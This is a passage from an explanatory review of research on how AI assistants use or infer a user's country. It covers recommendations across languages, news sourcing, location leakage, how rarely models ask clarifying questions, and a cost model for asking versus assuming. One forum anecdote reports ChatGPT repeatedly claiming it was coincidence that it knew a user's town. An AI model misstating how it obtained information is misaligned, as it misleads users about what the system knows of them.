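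Six runs are enough to show large differences, but not to show that something never happens. A product that appears in 30% of answers would still be missing from all six runs about 12% of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12), so "None" in the table is best read as "rarely".

ChatGPT's first recommendation also changed between identical runs for four of six kinds of software, in both Berlin and Oslo. The API was just as unstable. A screenshot of one answer is therefore weak evidence of what an assistant usually recommends. Żatuchin compared first choices in English and the local language, and found a difference that was unlikely to be chance in Norway (p = 0.015) but less clear in Germany (p = 0.061).

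Counting product names across languages can produce false matches. Kolay is a Turkish supplier, but the word also means "easy". An early version of the analysis counted the supplier in four of the six Turkish answers from Berlin, but all four were using the adjective.

Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how visible brands are in AI answers. A finding that English tests miss local markets may help the company sell more of these measurements. He discloses this and has published the records of all the runs, so others can check the counts.

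He also reports that the API gave an American answer when he asked in English, which he attributes to the API having no information about the user's location. In the runs with web search, an automatic US setting like the one in the forum thread could be another cause, although he used a newer model.

### When neither language nor location mattered

For comparison, Żatuchin asked for project management software for a small marketing agency. No domestic product appeared in any language or city he tested. In Berlin, Oslo and Istanbul, every answer named ClickUp, Asana and Teamwork, whichever language he used.

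He had chosen this category because he thought it had no strong domestic products, but he later found several, including Stackfield in Germany and Scoro in Estonia. He now suggests that national regulation is what matters. Accounting software has to follow a country's tax and filing rules, while an agency in Oslo can manage its projects with the same tool as one in Berlin.

This is plausible, but two categories are too few to establish it. Global products may hold more of the market for project management than for accounting. Żatuchin proposes testing a category that has strong local products but little national regulation. If regulation is the reason, language and location would matter most where an answer for the wrong country does the most damage.

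### Four users looking for the news

Location can also affect which sources an assistant uses. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, tested this with questions about 1,901 news events from nine Latin American countries. They sent the questions to three search engines (Google, Bing and Yahoo) and to four language models with web search, specifying a country in each model's search settings.

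They compared four kinds of user. A local is in the country where the event happened and writes in its language, while a tourist is there but writes in English. A diaspora user is in the United States and writes in the event country's language, and a foreigner is in the United States and writes in English. The table shows, in percentage points, how each model's share of domestic news outlets differed from the search engines' average.

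| User | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o mini | Grok 3 | Perplexity Sonar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | −9.2 | −3.6 | −9.5 | −11.6 |
| Diaspora | −4.1 | +1.5 | +2.1 | −1.5 |
| Tourist | +1.0 | +5.9 | −7.6 | −3.7 |
| Foreigner | −0.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 | +1.8 |

Local users got a smaller share of domestic news from all four models than from search engines, where the share was only 41.3%. For other users, the result varied by model, and three of the differences (+1.5, +1.0 and −0.4) could be due to chance.

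Local and diaspora users write in the same language, so comparing them shows what location adds. Supplying the local country made a smaller difference for the models (about 5 points for Claude and GPT-4o mini) than for the search engines (about 10 for Perplexity and 12 for Grok). These figures are rough because some systems were unavailable in some countries. Kerche and colleagues note that Perplexity didn't seem to adapt to the user's location at all.

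The researchers also measured how often a system returned to the same outlets:

effective number of outlets = 1 ÷ probability that outlets picked from two different answers match

If the chance of a match is 1 in 20, the effective number is 20, however many outlets each answer lists. For local users asking about one country, it was 16 for GPT-4o mini, 18 for Perplexity, 24 for Google, 29 for Claude, 42 for Grok, 45 for Yahoo and 54 for Bing. Claude and Grok used more diverse news than Google for these users, although the study's title says that language models use less diverse news than search engines. In English, all four models used less diverse news than all three search engines.

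A low share of domestic news is sometimes reasonable. Some of the events, such as a Texas judge's ruling on the deportation of Venezuelans, took place partly in the United States, and American newspapers are an obvious source for those. This affects the 41.3% figure more than the comparison between models and search engines, since both received the same questions. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

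### Location leakage

An assistant that knows the user's country may bring it up for no reason. Col and Chan (2026), in *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, call this location leakage. They gave models requests that had nothing to do with place, together with a country, and calculated:

leakage rate = replies that mention the supplied country ÷ all replies

When Qwen3-8B was asked for a metaphor involving time and told that the user was in Kiribati, it wrote that time is "a tide in Kiribati".

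The main test combined 100 open-ended requests with 193 countries, giving 19,300 replies per model in most conditions. Without a location, at most 0.04% of replies mentioned the country. The table shows the percentage that mentioned it when the researchers supplied the location.

| Model | Profile before the message | System prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.3 | 21.6 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.2 | 12.5 | 24.4 |
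| Qwen3-8B | 14.1 | 6.7 | 21.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.0 | 3.8 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5 nano | 9.3 | 12.2 | 10.3 |

One of these figures is doubtful. In a more detailed breakdown for Llama, Col and Chan give the leak rate with the profile as 22.29%, but the 1,714 leaks they list among 19,300 replies make it 8.9%. The printed rate would be right if the count came from about 7,700 replies, but nothing in the paper confirms this. The counts and rates for the other two methods agree, so the overall range of 3.8% to 31.7% stands.

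The paper's most striking number, a 793-fold increase for Llama, comes from dividing 31.72 by a rounded 0.04. The actual counts, 6,121 and 8, give a 765-fold increase. Neither ratio is precise, because the comparison group had only eight leaks.

The rates depend on what counts as a leak. A program searched each reply for the country's name or any word of that name longer than three letters. This misses replies that mention a city but not the country, so it would miss the paper's own example of a film plot set in Sydney unless the reply also named Australia. It can also overcount, because any reply containing the word "islands" counts as a leak for a user in Solomon Islands.

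The instructions may also have encouraged leakage. The system prompt that Col and Chan show told the model to "avoid being generic", and mentioning the user's country is an easy way to do that.

Some leaks may not be mistakes. A film plot has to be set somewhere, and Sydney is a reasonable choice for an Australian user. Without the user's location, the model might well have chosen Los Angeles. The Kiribati metaphor is more clearly a mistake, because the request didn't call for a place. If the user published the metaphor, it could also reveal where they live.

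### A profile that reads "Unknown"

Col and Chan also tried replacing the country with the word "Unknown". Llama sometimes treated this as the name of a place, in phrases such as "the best vacation spots for Unknown locals". The leakage rate was 0.5% with "Unknown" in the profile, 2.2% with it in the system prompt and 2.9% with it in both. These rates are 12 to 72 times the rate with no location.

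They conclude that the profile encourages leakage even when it contains no country. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because the two rates measure different things. The program looked for country names when no location was given, but for the word "Unknown" when the location was "Unknown". That word can appear in a story for other reasons, so a fair comparison would count how often it appears when there is no profile. The vacation example does show that an empty field can confuse a model, so a developer who doesn't know the user's location should probably leave the line out.

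### Training that didn't help

The researchers then tried to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to ignore the location. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. They paired all 193 countries with the same neutral reply to teach the models that the country made no difference.

Llama's leakage rate went from 13.74% to 13.56%, and Qwen's from 12.80% to 12.88%. Chance could easily explain both changes. Col and Chan conclude that this bias is deeply ingrained in the models and that light training can't remove it. Qwen's rise of 0.08 percentage points is no evidence for their description of it as resisting the training.

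One training method failed, but others might work. The paper also doesn't report testing the much simpler remedy of telling the model to use the location only when the answer depends on it.

### When to use the location

Whether a location helps depends on what the question is about. Suppose the Londoner on holiday in Sydney asks an assistant four questions, and the only information the assistant has about the user is that the connection is in Sydney.

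| Request | What the answer depends on | What to do with "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Will it rain this afternoon? | Where the user is now | Use it |
| What is the emergency number? | Where the user is now | Use it, and say that the number is for Australia |
| When does the tax year end? | Where the user pays tax | Treat it as a guess, and say so |
| Write a metaphor about time | Neither | Ignore it |

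A supplied location is useful for weather questions. In November 2024, the programmer Simon Willison posted a screenshot in which ChatGPT answered the single word "weather" with the forecast for Half Moon Bay, California. If a VPN had made the user appear to be in another city, they would probably have noticed as soon as they read its name.

A wrong emergency number is harder to spot, since it is only a few digits, so the reply should name the country.

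The connection is most likely to mislead on the tax question. If the assistant answers only "30 June", the Londoner can't see that it chose a tax system based on where they are now. If it answers "Your connection appears to be in Australia, where the tax year ends on 30 June", they can spot the mistake at once. A home address in London would have been a better guide, so it matters which kind of location the model receives. A developer could write "Estimated from the internet connection: Sydney" instead of "Location: Sydney", which would give the model a reason to use the location for weather but be cautious about using it for tax.

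Users may also find it less unsettling when an assistant uses their location if it says how it got it. In *How did ChatGPT determine my location?*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user describes asking about blankets and getting a reply that began "since you're in" and named their town, which they had never mentioned in a chat. When they asked how it knew, ChatGPT repeatedly claimed it was a coincidence. An assistant could reasonably consider the local climate when recommending a blanket, but it should be able to explain how it knew where the user was.

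## Do models notice missing context, and do they ask?

An assistant with no reliable sign of the user's country can ask for it instead of answering, but it first has to notice that the information is missing. Models, including recent ones, seldom ask. How well they notice missing information is harder to judge, because models that flag most unclear questions also flag many clear ones. No study so far reports how often assistants ask when the missing fact is the country.

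### Judging a question and answering it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 questions from *AmbigQA*, a set of Google searches that annotators had checked for more than one plausible answer. The annotators had marked 575 of the 1,000 as ambiguous. In one setting the models answered the questions, and in another they judged whether each was ambiguous. GPT-5-nano then checked the answers for clarifying questions, and counted any reply that contained one, even if it also gave an answer. The table shows the percentages for six models.

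| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Asked about ambiguous questions | Asked about clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 15.0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

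Eight of the ten models recognised between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, yet none asked for clarification on more than 4.9%. Su and Cardie call this "knowing but not showing" and suspect that training rewards models for replies that raters find helpful rather than for admitting uncertainty.

The models rarely asked for clarification, and they were also poor at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones. GPT-4o judged 80% of the ambiguous questions to be ambiguous, but also 62% of the clear ones. Qwen2.5-14B flagged both kinds about equally often, so its judgments were nearly useless. Claude Sonnet was the most accurate of the ten models, but if half the questions were ambiguous, it would be right only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

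Some of the questions counted as false alarms may really be ambiguous. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang and colleagues mostly avoided the *AmbigQA* labels because annotators had been inconsistent about how much uncertainty made a question ambiguous. But GPT-4.1 also flagged 52% of the versions that people had reworded to have a single answer, so doubtful labels can't explain all the false alarms.

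Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate and their questions even rarer. Claude Haiku's asking rate on ambiguous questions fell from 4.9% to 2.4%, and Claude Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. GPT-4o recognised 62% of ambiguous questions instead of 80%, although it also raised fewer false alarms. Su and Cardie suspect that models treat a supporting passage as a sign that the question has an answer. Similarly, an assistant that looks up the tax year and finds an IRS page could fail to notice that it doesn't know the user's country.

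The instructions told the models to answer the questions directly, which may have contributed to the low rates. The models were also old when the study came out in May 2026. The newest OpenAI model was GPT-4.1, and the text names Claude 3.5 models, though one table lists Claude 4.5.

### Newer models still answer first

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, found that GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 5.1% of the ambiguous *AmbigQA* questions. They also built a test, VagueBench, by taking 250 complete, real requests to a commercial assistant and making two vaguer versions of each. For example, a request to summarise an article in five bullet points about its economic implications might become "Help me work on this article".

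Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked a question in response to 8% to 9% of the vague requests. GPT-5.4 did so for about 1.6% of requests when only the goal was unclear and 10.8% when details were missing too. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below 4% in both cases. Larger models were not consistently more likely to ask.

A low rate on this test isn't always a failure. The researchers treat a question as the right response to every vague request, and they classify each first reply as either a question or an answer, with no separate category for replies that state an assumption. Someone who asks for a laptop recommendation without giving a budget might be happy with one suggestion at each of three prices.

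Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) counted stated assumptions separately in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*. They studied deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write a long report with citations. To find out what people leave out, they collected 203 pairs of first and final queries from three junior researchers, who had rewritten their questions until the answers satisfied them. In 176 of the pairs, the final query contained information missing from the first. The most common addition, in 45% of those 176, was scope, meaning the time, place, population or field the question covered.

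They then removed this kind of information from the questions in three existing test sets and sorted the agents' replies into three groups. The table gives the percentage of replies in each group as a range across the test sets.

| Agent | Information removed | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | Scope only | 0–1.7 | 5.2–42.9 | 57.1–93.1 |
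| DR Tulu | Scope only | 0 | 6.6–41.7 | 58.3–93.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Scope only | 0 | 2.6–15.3 | 84.7–97.4 |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | Scope, technical terms and preferences | 12.6–18.1 | 7.6–32.6 | 54.7–74.3 |
| DR Tulu | Scope, technical terms and preferences | 0.2–1.0 | 12.6–51.0 | 48.0–87.2 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Scope, technical terms and preferences | 0.5–2.0 | 6.0–18.0 | 80.0–92.8 |

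GPT-5.4 asked for clarification fairly often when the question had almost no specific details left, but hardly ever when only the scope was missing. A missing country resembles the second case, because the rest of the question is usually intact.

Removing the scope often changed what an agent wrote about. One question concerned an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsil operation. Without the operation, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score for covering the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Its reply was not unreasonable, because the shortened question made sense as a general question about the drug and gave no sign that the user meant tonsils. "No awareness" therefore includes many cases where a careful person would have noticed nothing either. By contrast, "When does the tax year end?" can't be answered with a date unless the country is known.

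Agents cited sources that supported their claims about as often for shortened questions as for complete ones, so a report can be well sourced and still answer a question the user didn't ask. For example, a report that covers Chinese unemployment insurance law throughout and cites Chinese sources would look fine even if the user was asking about Germany.

In three of four comparisons, replies that stated an assumption lost more quality than replies that showed no awareness of the missing context. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice a gap mainly when it is large, and a large gap lowers the score whatever the agent does, so the result doesn't show that stating the assumption did harm. Asking would have done little for DR Tulu, because its public version couldn't take a follow-up message.

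### When agents do ask

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that operate a web browser, and it includes the newest models in any of these studies. A language model played 44 different users, such as a retired person or a busy manager. Each user described a task in their own words, often leaving out requirements, and answered any questions the agent asked. Nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, completed 3,330 runs.

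The agents asked 609 questions in total, so they asked in at most 18% of runs. Only 24% of the questions were about a requirement that the user had left out. Requiring an agent to ask evidently doesn't help much if it asks about the wrong thing. When Li and colleagues made GPT-6 Astra ask at least one question before it acted, its average score on the users' requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421.

Of the runs that scored worse than the original, fully worded task, 17% lost points only on requirements the user had never mentioned. In 60%, the agent acted on what the user said and still got something wrong, so missing information was not the agents' main problem. Unstated requirements accounted for 23% of the worse runs with simulated older users and 6% with simulated experts. This suggests that the people who leave the most out may depend most on good questions, though real users might behave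 differently.

*Asking but Missing* (2026) found that models were more willing to ask in a narrower task, where people query data in ordinary language. In the test's question-raising phase, every model raised at least one question for most requests. In a sample of requests that the models later got wrong, most of the questions were about decisions that were really open. But some models covered more of the open decisions than others, and those whose questions were most often relevant tended to cover fewer.

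### Underestimating how much is missing

Some questions can't be answered from the country alone. How much notice an employer must give, for example, often depends on the country and on how long the person has worked there. An assistant that learns that the user works in Berlin and answers straight away has noticed that it needed the country but overlooked the length of employment.

Huang and colleagues measured this in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, using 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and general knowledge. Each structured problem has a known minimal sufficient set, the smallest set of missing facts that would settle the answer whatever their values. For the notice period, the set might be {country, length of service}, so its size, k, would be 2.

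In one test, models had to say how many facts were missing from logic problems, choosing from zero to four or "not sure". They answered "zero" for only 0.6% of the incomplete problems on average, so they almost always noticed that something was missing. But when two or more facts were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time. When exactly two were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

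Naming the missing facts was even harder. No model picked exactly the right set more than 40% of the time when two facts were missing, or more than 20% when three were. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only slightly. The models solved the logic problems when given all the missing values, so lack of reasoning ability was not the cause.

The near-perfect rate of noticing probably doesn't carry over to ordinary chat, because asking "How many facts are missing?" is a strong hint that some are. The structured problems were also all missing one to four facts, so the 0.6% doesn't show how often a model would report missing facts in a complete problem, which was the weakness in Su and Cardie's results.

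In longer exchanges, models often stopped asking before they had enough information. A poor first question did little harm if the next one was good. For 12 of 14 models, when the model found a needed fact only on its second question, it ended with enough information almost as often as when it found one on its first, within 5 percentage points. Order mattered more in medical problems, where one finding determines which test is relevant next. It can also matter in questions about public services, since it makes little sense to ask which Australian visa someone has before establishing that they are in Australia.

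A correct answer doesn't prove that a model had the information it needed. In a separate check with multiple-choice medical cases, a 30-billion-parameter model got 58% to 69% right from the opening information alone. An assistant that always assumes the user is in the United States will likewise be right for every American user, and those users won't notice that it never checked.

### How a system can detect a gap

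The simplest method is to ask a model whether the question is complete. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* does this with Qwen3-4B, a small general model that Huang and colleagues did not train for the task. They prompted it to reason about each question and then label the question "fully specified" or "underspecified", without defining either term. Averaged over two labelled sets, it was right 74% of the time. Larger models did no better. Qwen3-32B scored 71% and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70%.

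A system with a 26% error rate could often interrupt people unnecessarily. If one question in ten lacked a needed fact, and the classifier were equally accurate on complete and incomplete questions, it would correctly flag 74 out of 1,000 questions and wrongly flag 234.

When the researchers also had a language model rewrite the flagged questions to make them complete, GPT-4o's score on one set of Google searches rose from 37% to 57%. But the rewriting model had seen the correct answers, so it knew which details to add. An assistant can't rewrite "What's the capital?" in the same way, because only the user knows which country they mean.

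A prompt can also tell the model to ask when something is missing. Zhang and colleagues compared such a prompt with Uncertainty of Thoughts, a method that plans questions by how much uncertainty they are likely to remove. The table shows how often Qwen3.5-27B asked, in percent.

| Method | Goal unclear | Goal unclear and details missing | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
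| Prompt that encourages questions | 38.4 | 47.2 | 42.8 |
| Uncertainty of Thoughts | 58.8 | 62.4 | 56.4 |

The jump from 1.6% to 38.4% seems to have come mostly from the prompt making the model ask more often, not at better moments, since the prompted model asked about complete requests as readily as about vague ones (last column). Zhang and colleagues instead take the jump as confirmation that the model already has the ability to ask and merely suppresses it. Training the same model made it far better at distinguishing vague requests from complete ones.

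Another approach looks for disagreement. Su and Cardie describe a method from 2025 in which a model answers the same question several times and an analysis of the answers shows whether the question was ambiguous. Suppose a model answers the tax question ten times and gives 31 December six times, 5 April three times and 30 June once. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, puts a number on the spread:

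entropy = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.3 bits

Ten identical answers would give an entropy of zero. The same measure can compare possible questions. In the game of Twenty Questions, Huang and colleagues scored each of a model's questions by its expected information gain:

expected information gain = entropy before the reply − average entropy after the reply

If the model's ten answers reflect its uncertainty about the user, asking "Which country do you pay tax in?" provides the full 1.3 bits, because any reply determines the date. "Do you pay tax in the UK?" provides about 0.9 bits, because a "no" still leaves two possible countries, and "How old are you?" provides none.

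Both calculations depend on the model's own probabilities, which is a serious weakness when the model defaults to the US. If it assigns 98% to the United States and 1% to each of the other two countries, the entropy is only about 0.16 bits and a question hardly seems worthwhile, even though the person in Sydney needs it just as much as before. A low sampling temperature has a similar effect because it can make a mild preference look like near certainty.

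A model's answers can also disagree because it lacks the relevant knowledge. If it gives five different dates for an obscure battle, asking the user where they live won't help.

When the user's country is unknown, a system could avoid both problems by having the model answer the question separately for several likely countries. If the answers differ, the country matters, even if the model would have assumed the United States every time. If they agree, the system doesn't need to ask. This method requires several answers per question and works only if the model knows the local facts.

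### What people ask about

People don't ask about every ambiguity either. Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025), in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, studied 100 conversations from a Minecraft building game. One player, the architect, can see the target structure but can't touch the blocks. The other, the builder, places them following the architect's instructions.

The conversations contained 40 expressions, such as "that" or "the red end", that could refer to more than one thing. Only one was close to the subject of a later clarification question. The ambiguity often made no difference, as when an architect said "that's perfect" and the builder didn't need to know exactly what "that" was.

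But the builders did ask when the instructions lacked a fact they needed. One builder, told to add two blocks to make a T, asked "what color blocks?" Another asked which way a pair of blocks should face. The 100 conversations contained 182 clarification questions, and 77% of the conversations had at least one. So people let ambiguous words pass but ask about missing details. A missing country is much more like the missing block colour than like an ambiguous word such as "that".

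The builders also asked 218 confirmation questions, often "like that?" after placing a few blocks. This is close to stating an assumption, since the builder acts on a guess and invites correction. It works well in Minecraft because the architect can see a misplaced block at once. A user who reads "The tax year ends on 31 December" has nothing to compare it with, so an assistant has more reason than a builder to ask, or at least to name the country.

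Madge and colleagues also had language models take over at points in the conversations where a question might have helped. At the 16 ambiguous references to objects or places in the game, Llama 3.3 asked a relevant question five times, while the human builders never did. Madge and colleagues conclude that models ask more about ambiguous references than people do, and less about the task. The comparison favours the models, because they were told that they "MUST include a question" if anything was potentially unclear, and the people were not. The models in Su and Cardie's test, which were told simply to answer, asked almost no questions.

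### The missing country

None of these studies reports how often models ask when a question lacks only a country. Su and Cardie list "locale" as one of six types of ambiguity. Their example is the 2018 start date of *MasterChef Junior*, which differs between the United States and Britain. They compare how often models and people attribute an ambiguity to each type, but don't report how often the models asked about each. Wen and colleagues group place with time, population and field. The nearest available figure for a recent model is that GPT-5.4 asked about missing scope in 0% to 1.7% of cases, but those cases were research questions, not everyday ones.

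Tests that do focus on countries do not measure how often models ask for clarification. Mor-Lan and colleagues grouped clarifying questions with other replies that gave no definite answer, and Wang and Suresh had no label for such questions. Mukherjee and colleagues wrote questions whose correct answer depends on an unstated country, but gave each one four answer options, so a model could not ask which country was meant.

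Sorting Su and Cardie's existing results by type would add little, because the models rarely asked. Claude Haiku asked most often, but on only about 28 of the 575 ambiguous questions, and probably few of those were about a country.

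## When is it better to ask, to state an assumption, or just to answer?

When a question doesn't name the country, the best reply depends on how likely the assistant is to guess correctly, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and how much trouble asking would cause. By a rough calculation, it is best to guess silently when a mistake hardly matters, name the assumed country when a mistake would be a nuisance, and ask when a mistake could make someone lose a lot of money or a legal right. In an emergency, the assistant should give the emergency phone numbers for the most likely countries before asking anything.

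### Putting a price on each reply

Suppose someone asks in English when the tax year ends, and the assistant has no other clue to their country. Using invented numbers, say there is a 0.7 probability that they pay tax in the United States, 0.25 that they pay it in either the UK or Australia, and 0.05 that they pay it somewhere else.

Answering one clarifying question counts as 1 unit of trouble. Stating the assumption adds 0.1 units, because everyone has to read a few extra words, and listing three countries adds 0.6. If the assistant names the wrong country, the user notices 80% of the time and corrects it, which adds 1 unit. A user who doesn't notice acts on the wrong answer, which adds L units.

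For a stated assumption, everyone pays the 0.1, and the 30% of users who live outside the United States face a further cost:

expected cost = 0.1 + 0.3 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × L)

The table gives the expected cost of each reply for three values of L.

| Reply | Formula | L = 1 | L = 10 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent assumption | 0.3 × L | 0.30 | 3.00 | 30.00 |
| Stated assumption | 0.34 + 0.06 × L | 0.40 | 0.94 | 6.34 |
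| Multi-country answer | 0.6 + 0.05 × L | 0.65 | 1.10 | 5.60 |
| Clarifying question | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Making a silent assumption is best when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, stating the assumption is best when it is 10, and asking is best when it is 100. The best choice changes at penalties of about 1.4 and 11. A general answer, such as "Your tax authority publishes the dates", isn't in the table because looking up the date would probably take the user more effort than answering a question.

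An oven temperature in the wrong unit might have an L of 1, since most cooks would spot it. A wrong date might have an L of 10 if someone plans their paperwork around it and has to redo it. If the worker in Berlin doesn't learn that they must report to the employment agency and loses part of their benefit, L is closer to 100.

L, the loss from a wrong answer, can differ between people who ask the same question. Someone who wants to know when the tax year ends for a pub quiz loses little if the answer is wrong, but a freelancer who is about to file may lose a lot. An assistant can often tell which kind of person is asking from other details in the message, such as a mention of an unpaid bill or a letter from the tax office.

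### Where the result could change

When L is 10, stating the assumption beats asking by only 0.06. Asking would be better if fewer than about 78% of users noticed the wrong country. The assistant can raise this share by putting the country at the start of the reply, where readers are more likely to see it.

The multi-country answer is never the best option in the table, partly because the calculation assumes that everyone whose country isn't listed acts on one of the wrong answers. Someone in Auckland who sees dates for the United States, the UK and Australia would probably realise that none of them applies. If 80% of these people noticed and asked again, the list would have a penalty of 0.74 at an L of 10, the lowest of any reply. Its penalty would remain the lowest for any L between 6 and 36.

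Average losses also obscure differences between users. At an L of 10, a silent assumption causes no loss for an American user and a loss of 10 for everyone else. Stating the assumption raises the American's loss to 0.1 and lowers the average loss for everyone else to 2.9. A developer who cares about users in smaller countries may therefore want assistants to name the country even when L is about 1 and the silent assumption causes slightly less loss on average.

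The US default is a more serious problem, because the assistant has to estimate the probabilities itself. Suppose it estimates a 0.98 probability that the user is American, when the true figure is 0.7. If L is 100, it will calculate an expected loss of about 0.52 for stating an assumption, and will do that instead of asking. The true expected loss is 6.34. An assistant that greatly overestimates the probability of one country can therefore follow the right rule and still ask far too rarely.

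### When there is no time to ask

*Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) suggests that systems should ask more often when the stakes are high and less often when time is short. In an emergency, both conditions apply, so the advice conflicts.

Suppose someone writes "What number do I call for an ambulance?" and gives no location. A wrong number carries a penalty of 100, as before, but waiting for another exchange of messages now carries 50, and reading three numbers carries 2. These figures are also invented. The expected penalty is 50 for a clarifying question and 30 for a silent assumption. It is about 18 for a stated assumption, because a user who notices the mistake still has to wait for the right number. Listing the numbers for three countries is by far the best choice, with an expected penalty of 7 (2 + 0.05 × 100).

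The reply could be "Call 911 in the US, 999 in the UK or 000 in Australia. If you're somewhere else, tell me where." The user can act on the first sentence without reading the second. If the service gives the assistant a location estimated from the user's internet connection, the assistant should put that country's number first.

The same order makes sense for crisis lines. The psychologists in Hart's report feared that someone in acute distress might give up after one wrong number, but a long list could also be hard for that person to use. Two or three numbers, each labeled with its country, are a reasonable compromise.

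### Letting an assistant do the calculation

Researchers have built similar calculations into assistants. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate how much a question would improve the final result:

value of information = expected value of the best action after the user's answer − expected value of the best action now

The assistant asks only if a question would prevent more loss than it adds. In the tax example, the best reply without a question has a loss of 0.94 when L is 10. Asking would avoid that loss but add a loss of 1, so the assistant shouldn't ask. When L is 100, the best reply without a question is the list. Its loss is 5.60, far more than the loss of 1 from asking, so the assistant should ask.

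Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. To vary the stakes, they made a correct diagnosis worth 10 points and a correctly guessed animal worth 1. The alternatives included never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, and asking until the model's reported confidence reached a threshold. The method matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task. In the mixed guessing and diagnosis test, when the penalty was only 0.01 points per question, it scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best confidence threshold.

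The researchers describe the method as free of parameters, but someone still has to set the penalties for making a mistake and for asking a question. In the experiments, the researchers set them. In an ordinary chat, the assistant would have to judge L from the message. It would also have to estimate the probabilities. The method does this by prompting the language model, so a model with a strong US default would probably underestimate the value of asking about the country.

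Expected information gain, which *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* used to score questions, doesn't account for the stakes. If an assistant is equally unsure of the country in a question about oven temperatures and one about visa deadlines, asking for the country has the same expected information gain in both, even though only the visa mistake could be serious. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) compares choosing questions by information gain with choosing them by the value of the information, and reports that the value-based approach completed more tasks successfully with fewer questions.

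Developers can also train a model to decide when to ask, instead of having it calculate the value of a question each time.

### Asking about one request in ten

Zhang and Choi limited how often a system could ask. They had each system rank requests by how much a clarification would help, then gave it the clarification for only the top 10%, 20% or 30%. A system that ranks well gets most of the benefit from a few questions. It wouldn't ask about "She's from Boston", for example, because the speaker almost certainly doesn't mean Boston, Georgia.

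Intent-Sim, a ranking method, has the model write a clarifying question, then answer it ten times as the user. If the answers differ, the request is probably unclear. Comparing the model's final answers is less reliable because they can also differ when the model lacks knowledge, which shouldn't affect Intent-Sim. A model that doesn't know the date of an obscure battle may give several dates, but when it answers as the user, it should still name the same battle each time.

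The gains were modest. On questions from *AmbigQA*, GPT-3 obtained 17% of the possible improvement from clarifying 10% of the questions, compared with the 10% expected from choosing at random. A simpler method that compared the model's final answers did equally well. The models were also old. A real assistant would have a harder task, because here another model wrote the clarifying questions after seeing the possible meanings.

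People who intend a less common meaning gain the most from a clarifying question. Clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy from 51.8% to 61.8% when the researchers weighted meanings by how common they were, and from 22.7% to 40.8% when they weighted all meanings equally. Someone in a small country that shares its language with a much larger one should benefit in the same way.

A fixed limit on questions works badly when the stakes vary. Suppose an assistant can ask about only one of two requests. It has a 50% chance of guessing wrong on an oven temperature, where a mistake does 1 unit of harm, and a 30% chance of guessing wrong on a visa deadline, where a mistake does 100 units. If it picks the question most likely to improve an answer, it will ask about the oven. But the expected harm from guessing is 0.5 for the oven and 30 for the visa, so asking about the visa would prevent more harm.

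### Do people weigh the same things?

People follow a similar pattern when they ask questions, at least in imagined situations. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people to choose replies in various scenes. In one, a customer walks into a bar and asks, "What drinks do you have?" The bar had either four or eight drinks, half cocktails and half soft drinks. In some scenes the customer almost certainly wanted one kind, and in others they were equally likely to want either.

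Being unsure what the customer wanted made people more likely to ask when there were eight drinks, and more likely to list them all when there were four. This fits the advice to list the countries when three share a language but to ask when 20 do, as with Spanish in the test by Mor-Lan and colleagues.

In a second experiment, about 120 people rated how likely they would be to ask or act after an instruction such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" The kitchen had one, two or three closed cabinets. In other scenes, a mistake was more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. On a scale from 0 to 100, a second option raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but a third made almost no further difference. A more serious mistake raised it by only 4.5 points.

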